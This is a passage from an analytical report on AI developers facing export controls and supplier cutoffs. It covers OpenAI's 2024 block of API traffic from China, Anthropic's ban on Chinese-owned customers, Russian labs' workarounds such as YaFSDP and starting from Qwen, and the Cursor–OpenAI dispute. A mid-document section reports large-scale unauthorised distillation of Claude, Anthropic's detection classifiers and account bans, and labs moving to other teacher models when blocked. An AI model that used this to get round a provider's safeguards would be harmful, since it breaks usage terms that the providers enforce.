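The listed companies have no obvious lead in chips, which are harder to copy than code. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told The Straits Times that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were the best placed in domestic compute because they had invested early in data centres and hardware. He did not mention the Entity List, and none of the three had to give up American suppliers first. Tencent alone may move 15 billion yuan of spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers in 2027, about five times what Z.ai raised in that funding round.

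Of the three companies, Huawei has gained the most. Like its customers, it had to replace restricted technology, but the restrictions on Nvidia then brought it buyers who might never have considered its chips. iFlytek and Z.ai helped Huawei become a chip supplier, and they now have to queue with much larger companies for its chips.

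## Losing access to American models: Chinese developers and Cursor

Chinese developers have lost access to American models as well as American chips. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided to stop serving Chinese customers, though no export rule required it, and enforced the decision through their terms of service. Companies that had built products on American models needed a replacement, and Chinese laboratories quickly offered their own models. Laboratories that trained their models on American models' answers had a harder problem, because they wanted better answers than their own models could write.

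### OpenAI's block of July 2024

OpenAI never opened ChatGPT to users in China, but requests from China to its API, which lets other companies' programs use its models, often got through. According to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, cited in the newsletter *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*, OpenAI had enforced its regional limits only lightly.

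In late June 2024, Chinese developers began posting screenshots of an email from OpenAI. According to Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*, the email warned that from 9 July the company would take "additional measures to block API traffic" from places not on its list of supported countries. Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported that these included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Developers had about two weeks to find another supplier.

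OpenAI gave no specific reason for blocking access in China, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that no government had forced it to. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* suggests that the company may have been preparing for American rules on cloud access or feared that Chinese labs would train their models on its output.

Some customers could keep using OpenAI's models by buying them from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Microsoft sold the models through its Azure cloud, which it ran in China with a local partner, 21Vianet. On 25 June Microsoft's official WeChat account published instructions for moving from OpenAI to Azure. Customers told Lu that getting access was easy, though they had to apply with company details or a work email address. They could still lose access if Microsoft or the US government changed its policy.

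Chinese model developers competed for the remaining customers. Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens and Zhipu, now Z.ai, offered 150 million, according to Dong (2024). Baidu, the search company, gave new customers tokens equal to their OpenAI usage. It also advertised free migration but charged for further training, prompt tuning and custom development. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that nearly ten other companies, including iFlytek and Moonshot, offered similar discounts.

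The fixed allowances were large enough for a trial but not for running a busy product. A customer-service program handling 1,000 conversations a day at 2,000 tokens each would use 2 million tokens a day, so Alibaba's offer would last 11 days and Zhipu's 75. Baidu's offer was worth more to heavy users because it grew with their past usage.

It is unclear how many developers moved. DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, announced that it had integrated seven Chinese models, but Lu had heard little from customers by early July, and developers on social media doubted that Chinese models could replace OpenAI's immediately. Many had previously put up with unstable connections and paid intermediaries to reach OpenAI even though Chinese models were easily available, which supports this doubt. A Chinese technology outlet estimated that local models could replace GPT in 80 per cent of common uses, but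 Lu could not find out how it reached that figure.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic already refused customers based in China. On 4 September 2025 it extended the refusal to companies anywhere that are controlled by an unsupported country. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such a country. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore lost access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. The US government applied a similar test to large-scale chip rental 14 months later.

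Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies, wherever they operate, to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also said these companies could distill its models to improve their own. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 statement that the company had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He did not say what period the figure covered, and he was defending Anthropic's record in its dispute with the Pentagon, so a large number helped his case. Still, Anthropic gave up paying customers to keep its policy, which is an example of a supplier absorbing a constraint.

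By then Chinese companies had better substitutes than in 2024, among them open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot cut off its access, as it could with a paid API. The company can run the model itself, if it has the chips, or pay any of several hosts to do so. The developer can still decline to publish the next version.

### What it costs to change models

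Changing models usually takes much less work than changing chips because the model's owner has already done the difficult engineering. A developer that buys access to a model through an API sends and receives text and never touches the hardware. Many providers also accept requests in the same format. Zhipu advertised its GLM model in 2024 as fully aligned with OpenAI's products, according to BTW Media's *OpenAI terminates API service to China*. In the simplest case, the developer only changes the address its program sends requests to, the access key and the model name.

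Tomlin's contingent rerouting is practical for a company with a simple chatbot. Unlike a buyer of chips, it can use one model until the supplier withdraws, then switch to another within days. It can also keep an account with a second supplier at almost no cost, since it pays only for the tokens it uses.

Switching models costs more when a product depends on how a particular model responds. Developers adjust their prompts, the instructions they send with each request, by trial and error until they get the answers they want. A different model may follow the same instructions less closely or format its answers differently. Baidu's charge for prompt tuning reflects this work. A developer that has paid to fine-tune the supplier's model, which means training it further on the developer's own examples, usually keeps the examples but loses the tuned model and must pay for the training again.

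Switching an agent to a different model is harder than switching a chatbot because small differences in accuracy add up over many steps. A model that completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time finishes a 20-step task without an error 82 per cent of the time. A model that is correct 97 per cent of the time at each step does so 54 per cent of the time. The two would look almost the same in a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

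The developer also has to find out whether the replacement is worse, which can take more work than the switch. Suppose the old model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and the new one 88 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs about

7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

test questions for each model, where 7.84 is the constant for those two levels. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number, but somebody still has to write them and mark the answers. A company without such a test may learn about the difference from its customers.

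Coding tools may also become harder to switch. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) forecasts tighter integration between models and their harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

### Distillation keeps the dependence

To distil another company's stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models covertly and without permission.

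Distilled data could not replace the huge amount of text used in pre-training. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the roughly 190 million suspect exchanges that Anthropic counted in 2026 would contain 380 billion tokens, less than 3 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The exchanges are more useful in post-training, which requires good examples of reasoning, programming and multi-step work that a developer would otherwise have to pay experts to write or use compute to generate.

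A laboratory that works this way still depends on the American company that excluded it, although less directly than a company with a chatbot built on Claude. If the laboratory loses access, the model it has already trained keeps working, but it needs a better teacher model to improve its next one. It can distil from open-weight models instead, and many of their licences allow this, but it gains less from a model no stronger than its own.

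Distilling a model without permission breaks a contract, but Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Anthropic has asked the government for help and in the meantime relies on its own defences.

### The accusations and Moonshot's denial

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the success of R1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that Chinese firms had extracted large amounts of data from ChatGPT, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. OpenAI has since made similar claims about individuals associated with Moonshot.

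That February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three laboratories: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Tom's Hardware reports, it accused Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in a letter to two senators. Its largest count came in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Suspect exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
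|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, which press reports round to nearly 200 million. Anthropic also named SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no counts for them. The daily averages assume that Alibaba and Moonshot were active for the full three months. On that assumption, DeepSeek's average daily use of Claude was more than three times Moonshot's over the periods Anthropic counted, although its total was about half as large.

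The counts do not measure how much each model gained. Most of the Z.ai exchanges, for instance, were used to clean up data the company had already collected. Anthropic says more specifically that Alibaba's exchanges helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If so, Alibaba was relying on an American company for training data while designing its own chips to avoid depending on an American supplier.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind that judgement. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with all seven companies and has consistently supported export controls on China.

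Moonshot denied in July that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, telling the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This does not directly contradict the count Anthropic published two months later, because a model can improve through a better architecture and also learn from Claude's answers. Moonshot disputes how much distillation contributed, and only Moonshot has the training data that would settle that.

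### Did the safeguards slow Chinese models?

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. It uses programs called classifiers to detect signs of large-scale copying, and it can require users to prove their identity. Claude shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training another model.

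Reuters' unnamed sources, cited in The Business Times, partly blamed these defences for slower progress at Z.ai and Moonshot. Both companies also faced new limits on compute, so the size of the effect is unknown. People close to a delayed project may have reasons to blame an outside cause, though it is unflattering for a Chinese laboratory to admit that it relied on copying Claude.

Anthropic's account supports part of this. The company says Z.ai gave up trying to learn cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards, and turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Reuters' source says Moonshot similarly began distilling from Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use.

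Moonshot appears to have diversified its teachers without ending its dependence on American models. One company's defences are less effective on their own when more teachers are available. If Google and Meta adopted similar safeguards, Moonshot would lose its substitutes, just as the November rule on remote access affected Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe together.

### Cursor and the cutoff that never came

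A dispute between American companies provides a contrast. Cursor is a programming tool whose users can choose among models from several suppliers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia. Cursor then had the same owner as the Grok models, which compete with those of Cursor's suppliers.

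On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract and proposed to stop access on 12 November. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided, but OpenAI said it would not supply future models, including Astra. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

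Cursor was well prepared to lose OpenAI's models. In July it had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI unit and included it in every Cursor plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). It also had its own model, Composer. Anthropic promised more compute for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. IDC notes that users could also have kept OpenAI's models by connecting Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts.

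Engadget also reports that Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, said OpenAI's models served 5 per cent of Cursor's customers. He had reason to play down the loss, and OpenAI's share of revenue or tokens may have been different. Even so, a company in that position loses much less than a developer whose whole product runs on one model. However, some customers may have chosen Cursor because it offered every leading model, and they would have had a reason to leave even if they rarely used OpenAI's.

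Composer also depended on outsiders. According to daily.dev's summary of an InfoWorld article, Cursor built it by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Analysts warned that a Chinese base model might cause governance problems for large customers. Moonshot could not withdraw K2.5, but to improve Composer substantially, Cursor would eventually need a newer base model, either from another developer or from its own pre-training. SpaceX's Colossus supercomputer gave Cursor a realistic way to do its own pre-training, which few coding start-ups had.

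OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep supplying it. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* says the deal covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds stronger protections on how the models and their output are used. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. If OpenAI kept to its August notice in the meantime, Cursor's loss was about three months without OpenAI's newest models.

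OpenAI has not explained the reversal. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep a popular supplier's models in a product that had cost it $60 billion. Cursor's alternatives may have strengthened its position in the talks, but the published accounts do not show whether they did.

Cursor could negotiate because OpenAI objected to how the new owner might behave, which a contract can restrict. Anthropic objects to Chinese-owned companies because of their home country's laws, which no customer can promise to change. Having a second American supplier also helped Cursor more than it helped Chinese developers. OpenAI's quarrel with Musk gave Anthropic no reason to stop supplying Cursor, but Anthropic tightened its own ban a year after a Chinese developer could have moved from OpenAI to Claude in 2024.

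## Sber and Yandex: Russian developers after 2022

Chinese developers that lost access to Nvidia's chips could at least wait for Huawei's. Russian developers had no domestic alternative, because no Russian company makes an advanced AI chip. The two largest Russian developers are Sber, formerly Sberbank, and Yandex. Sber is Russia's biggest bank, majority-owned by the state, and develops the GigaChat models. Yandex runs the country's main search engine and an assistant called Alice.

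### What Russia lost in 2022

Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, Nvidia, AMD and Intel stopped selling to Russia. Nvidia went further than American sanctions required, since they covered only some of its products, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia suspends all sales to Russia, joining AMD and Intel*. Russia traditionally brought in only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue (Tom's Hardware). In October 2022 Nvidia closed its Moscow office and offered the 240 or so staff there jobs in other countries, as Silicon UK's *Nvidia Confirms Complete Russia Withdrawal* reports, so Russian customers lost local engineers as well as new chips.

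TSMC also stopped supplying Russian designers such as Baikal Electronics, which left them without a manufacturer. Russia's own commercial chip production had reached only about 90 nanometres, several generations behind SMIC's 7 nanometres.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers in March 2022. In April the United States froze Sber's American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. Nasdaq had already halted trading in Yandex's shares, which cut the company off from its main source of foreign capital. Many engineers left Russia.

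Yandex split in two in July 2024, when its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors for about $5.4 billion. The price included the discount of at least half that Moscow required of departing foreign owners. The Russian company kept the Yandex name, the search engine and most of the staff. The parent kept a data centre in Finland, a cloud business and about 1,300 staff, and renamed itself Nebius. Nvidia was among the investors who put $700 million into Nebius that December, and in September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent computing capacity from it for $17.4 billion. Nebius regained access to chips and capital by giving up the Russian market, which the Russian company could not do.

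### The machines that remained

Both companies had bought many AI chips just before the war. The November 2021 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, included three Yandex machines with 3,776 Nvidia A100s between them and a Sber machine with 792. By total processing performance (TPP), those 4,568 chips equal about 1,440 H100s. The cluster that ByteDance was reportedly renting from Aolani in Malaysia was about 57 times as powerful.

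These figures are old and leave out later purchases, but the official numbers are also low. Russia's national AI strategy put the country's supercomputer capacity at 0.073 exaflops in 2022 and set a target of 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, measured here on 64-bit numbers. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer reached 0.56 exaflops on the same kind of test with 14,400 H100s, so the 2030 target is equivalent to roughly 26,000 of those chips, less than a third of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster.

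Some restricted electronics have continued to reach Russia through intermediaries in other countries, which counts as evasion under the definitions used here. According to press reports based on trade records, these include servers with Nvidia chips. Neither Sber nor Yandex publishes an inventory, so the quantity available to them is unknown, but there are signs that it was not enough. Leave Russia, a database of corporate withdrawals, lists a February 2023 report that a shortage of Nvidia cards might slow Yandex's work on AI and drones. Two years later, Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chairman, said that Russian developers were short of computing power. According to Rambler's *В Сбере заявили о способности GigaChat на равных конкурировать с другими нейросетями*, he said Sber would follow its Chinese colleagues and try to get better results from cheaper training.

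### How YaFSDP saves time and memory

The clearest example of this kind of saving is YaFSDP, a library Yandex released in 2024 for training one large model on many GPUs.

In the simplest form of parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different text, and the GPUs then average their results. This fails when the model does not fit in one GPU's memory. At four bytes a parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 280 gigabytes, and the larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a method developed at Meta, instead gives each GPU a slice of the weights. With 256 GPUs, each slice is about 1.1 gigabytes. Before the GPUs compute a layer, they send each other the slices of it they are missing, and they delete those slices afterwards.

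FSDP saves memory but adds traffic between GPUs, and Yandex's engineers found two faults in it. It allocated memory dynamically and sometimes reserved much more than it needed. During the backward pass, which determines how to adjust each weight, small preparatory calculations delayed the transfers and left the GPUs waiting for data.

According to Turing Post, YaFSDP reserves two fixed blocks of memory at the start, one for odd-numbered layers and one for even-numbered layers. While a GPU computes layer 5 in one block, it receives the weights of layer 6 in the other. DeepSeek likewise overlapped transfers with computation on the H800. YaFSDP also splits each layer as a whole instead of one parameter group at a time, which reduces the number of separate operations.

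Saving memory also reduces the arithmetic needed for training. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of each layer, which take more than 110 gigabytes for Meta's Llama 2 70B with 8,192 tokens. Developers usually store about 5 gigabytes of them and recalculate the rest. With more free memory, they can store more and recalculate less.

Yandex (2024) advertised a speed-up of up to 26 per cent and a saving of up to 20 per cent in GPU resources. The benchmarks in *YaFSDP* (Khrushchev, Frolov and Vasilev, 2024), all run on A100s, show how much the benefit varies.

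| Model and number of GPUs | Tokens per sequence | Seconds per step with FSDP | Seconds per step with YaFSDP | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 256 | 2,048 | 9.76 | 7.17 | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, 256 | 2,048 | 8.87 | 6.97 | 21.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, 256 | 4,096 | 11.93 | 11.07 | 7.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, 128 | 8,192 | 2.31 | 2.25 | 2.3% |

In half of the 16 tests, the saving was under 9 per cent. The saving shrinks with longer sequences because the GPUs do more arithmetic per step but exchange the same weights, so they spend a smaller share of the time waiting for data.

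Yandex also said that the library could save about 150 GPUs when pre-training a 70-billion-parameter model, worth $0.5 million to $1.5 million a month. That assumes a price of $4.60 to $13.90 per GPU-hour. At the $2 DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, the saving would be about $216,000 a month. The number of GPUs saved matters more than the dollar value to a company that cannot buy them at normal prices, and 150 A100s would be about 4 per cent of the chips Yandex had in 2021.

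YaFSDP uses CUDA features to run data transfers and computation at the same time. Like DeepSeek's work on the H800, it makes Nvidia chips more useful, which also makes it harder for developers to switch to another platform.

### Training from scratch or starting from Qwen

A developer can save far more compute by not pre-training at all. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), a paper from the Russian bank T-Bank, describes two approaches in Russian development, pre-training a model domestically and adapting a multilingual one. T-Bank took the second and built its model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B. The model card lists 40 billion tokens of instruction data for the first stage of further training. By the approximation used earlier for DeepSeek's V3, that stage takes about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/400 of what V3 needed for pre-training.

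Sber trains GigaChat from scratch. This is the more expensive option, according to Rambler's *Как устроены российские конкуренты ChatGPT*, but it lets the developer control how much Russian text the model learns from.

Yandex has done both. It started its 2025 model YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Qwen2.5-32B, then ran its own training on Russian and other data. iPhones.ru's *Герман Греф заявил, что Яндекс дообучает (китайский) Qwen, и это не радует*, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that starting from Qwen's weights made some experiments up to 20 times faster.

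On 17 July 2026, Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, told the upper house of parliament that Sber had the only fully Russian model and that Yandex "fine-tunes Qwen". Yandex called this untrue and said it was still developing its own foundation models, kept the full development cycle in-house and did not depend on outside solutions, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» ответил на слова Грефа о зависимости компании от китайского ИИ* (2026).

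Gref was right about the 2025 model, and Yandex's denial is hard to reconcile with that unless "depend" means being unable to do without Qwen. He may also have been right about its successor. CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в опенсорс свою новую ИИ-модель, обученную с нуля* (2026) reports that Yandex's closed model, Alice AI LLM, has three times as many parameters as its newest open model and seven times as many active ones. This gives Alice AI LLM about 240 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, which is very close to the 235 billion and 22 billion of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. The similar size only suggests that Yandex started from Qwen's weights, because a developer can copy a published design and train its own.

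Yandex answered more convincingly in September by publishing the weights of Alice AI Foundation, which it says it trained from scratch on 18 trillion tokens. The model has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. In this case, though, outsiders can compare the weights directly.

The run was well within Yandex's reach. It needed about

6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion = 3.2 × 10²³ operations,

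a tenth of V3's pre-training. If Yandex got a third of the A100's peak speed, as DeepSeek did with the H800, its largest 2021 machine could finish in a little over three weeks. That does not mean Yandex used it, only that the chips bought before the war would have been enough for a model this small.

Yandex has not disclosed the cost of its new language model. Outside estimates in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026) range from 150 million roubles (roughly $2 million) for the main training run to about 4 billion roubles (roughly $47 million) if Yandex had rented Nvidia systems. Yandex expects to spend 3.5 billion roubles in 2026 on the people who write and grade training examples, an expense that chip sanctions do not restrict.

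Yandex also saved compute in preparing the data. Scoring every document with a large model would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so Yandex filtered the documents through a series of classifiers, starting with those that used the least compute. The more demanding classifiers processed only what was left. CNews reports that this cut the computation by tens of times and kept about 95 per cent of the useful documents.

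A Sber representative told Vedomosti that many models under 100 billion parameters already existed, and that a country's position depends on flagship models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. This is a fair objection from a competitor that has trained a 700-billion-parameter model.

### What Qwen replaces

A Russian company that starts from Qwen skips the pre-training run and the failed experiments that precede it. It also avoids a cutoff like OpenAI's in 2024, which covered Russia as well as China. But it still relies on Alibaba for the next version, and it inherits whatever Qwen learned in pre-training. Rambler warns that a model trained mostly on foreign text may distort meanings in Russian or describe events from another country's point of view.

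A Russian AI law that took effect on 1 September 2026 distinguishes between the two approaches. A "sovereign" model must have only domestic components, including code, architecture and infrastructure, while a "national" model may include foreign ones, such as open-source software. The government will award the labels under a procedure that starts in March 2027. Even GigaChat may not qualify as sovereign if officials count chips as infrastructure, since RB.RU's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat* reports that Sber has used Nvidia chips.

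### How far behind the frontier

In 2025 GigaChat 2 Max came sixth on MERA, a benchmark of Russian-language tasks, with a score of 0.67, behind models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 417*, found this ranking plausible but doubted Sber's other results. On a coding test, Sber's open-weight model scored 0.378 and its closed model scored 0.871, a gap he considered improbably large.

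Sber's later models are easier to check because it publishes their weights. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion parameters, about 40 per cent fewer than its predecessor, and needs about a quarter of the cache memory per token, according to Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*. GigaChat 4 followed in November 2026. Sber reported that in its own tests the model scored 86 in Russian dialogue, against 82 for Qwen 3.5 and 73 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks (NewsX's *Sber unveils next generation of GigaChat 4*). Sber named only open-weight competitors, so the comparison omits the leading American models. It also omits Moonshot's Kimi K3.

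In September Gref said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would persist, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). Sber's results fit that estimate, since GigaChat 4, if it really is level with DeepSeek's V4 models, arrived seven months after the V4 preview. A few days after Gref's speech, Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed that developing AI in Russia was difficult. BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reported that both companies admitted a lag behind China and the United States.

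Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, blamed a lack of compute for Russian AI models lagging behind Chinese ones. He said the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel and, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026), that Chinese companies are not limited in capacity. Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot would disagree, though their chip shortages are on a different scale. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, replied that larger models were running into limits and that how people use a model matters more. This view suits a government that cannot supply the chips, but it may be right for a bank's customer service.

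### Chinese chips, eventually

The government promotes both self-reliance and cooperation with China. In June 2025 the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, called domestic neural networks, supercomputers and components a key condition of technological sovereignty. Around the start of 2025, President Putin had instructed the government and Sber to develop AI cooperation with China. Domestic AI chips are still a goal, and for now this cooperation means buying Chinese chips.

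Sber has been slow to adopt Chinese AI chips. It and T-Bank began testing them in September 2025, according to three sources cited in Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026). Eight months later, during a visit to China, Gref said that Sber was not yet using them and hoped to do so gradually. He spoke of using GigaChat on Chinese chips, which suggests inference rather than training.

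VTB, another state-controlled bank, has come closer than the other companies to diversifying its hardware, by combining a new supplier with relocation. It began testing Chinese GPUs in April 2026 and said they ran more stably than the Nvidia chips it had used before. It is also building a training cluster through an AI centre in China, because equipment is hard to test and obtain in Russia.

### Absorption without a second supplier

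In the earlier invented example, a second platform that can deliver no extra compute brings an average gain of 5p − 5, which is never positive, however likely the restriction. Russian developers were in this position in 2022, so porting would have wasted money. The companies could only absorb the constraint and choose which part of their work to shrink.

Sber kept training its own models and accepted that they would lag. Yandex kept its products running but, for at least one generation, gave up pre-training its largest model. It has also designed models that use very few of their parameters per token. The model that generates answers in its search engine uses about 600 million of its 35 billion, less than 2 per cent. CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026) reports that more than 49 million people a month use those answers. A company can serve a national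 market this way, but it is much harder to catch up with a competitor that uses the same methods on 50 times as many chips.

Russian developers might lag further behind without Chinese research. They can read DeepSeek's papers and start from Alibaba's model weights, so they need to run fewer experiments themselves. Chinese chips would make up for more of what they lost in 2022. But their best substitutes for both American hardware and American models would then come from China, where developers are themselves waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

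## Anthropic: a shortage of chips and a dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic can legally buy any AI chip on the market, but it has been short of compute for most of its recent history. It responded by adding suppliers until it was using chips designed by four companies. In 2026 it also refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, and lost the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) as a customer.

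The compute shortage is unusually well documented because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, known as an S-1, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The evidence on the dispute comes from court rulings, law firms' accounts of them and statements by the two sides.

### Four designs of chip

Anthropic uses several kinds of chip partly because of how it was funded. Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in the company in 2023, and it spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, and Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU). Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, led the effort to use these chips as well as Nvidia's, and later added AMD's.

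By late 2025, demand for Claude, particularly for the programming tool Claude Code, exceeded what all of this could supply. Anthropic then signed dozens of contracts. The Information counted 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, worth about $517 billion, in the 11 months from October 2025, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). People with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company would have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027.

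The table lists the largest agreements in the S-1, as compiled by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Supplier | Chips | Stated amount | Dates | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | about $161 billion in rent | five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
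| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for breach or missing capacity |
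| Nscale | Nvidia | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | In limited cases |
| Lambda | Nvidia | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | In limited cases |
| AMD | AMD | more than $20 billion expected | from 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

TPUs account for about half of the total and Nvidia chips for just under a third. Amazon's contract accounts for about 14 per cent, though Anthropic does not separate Trainium from the other chips it uses there. These shares are rough because some amounts are minimums and others are maximums.

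Anthropic also uses smaller deals to fill gaps in its compute supply. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract with the newly launched Volta. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic reported total contractual obligations of $895.4 billion in its amended filing of 2 November and estimated a further $150–175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts.

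Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI was worth $1.25 billion a month in May, according to the investment firm InterCapital. By October the two companies had expanded it to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $37 billion a year.

The SpaceXAI contract is also the one Anthropic could lose most quickly. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, and SpaceXAI's Grok models compete with Claude, the same kind of conflict that OpenAI had over Cursor. But Anthropic pays SpaceXAI $37 billion a year, which gives SpaceXAI a reason to keep it as a customer, and Anthropic also supplies Claude to Cursor.

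All four chip designs also share a manufacturer, TSMC, which makes Nvidia's and AMD's advanced chips as well as TPUs and Trainium. Anthropic could withstand a dispute with any one designer, but an interruption at TSMC's factories in Taiwan would stop new deliveries from all four. Chinese developers who rented Nvidia chips in several countries were similarly exposed to a single American rule.

### The engineering cost

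Besides CUDA, Anthropic has to tune Claude for XLA, the Google compiler that translates a model into instructions for a TPU, and for Amazon's Trainium tools. It then has to make sure customers get the same quality of answer whichever chip runs the model.

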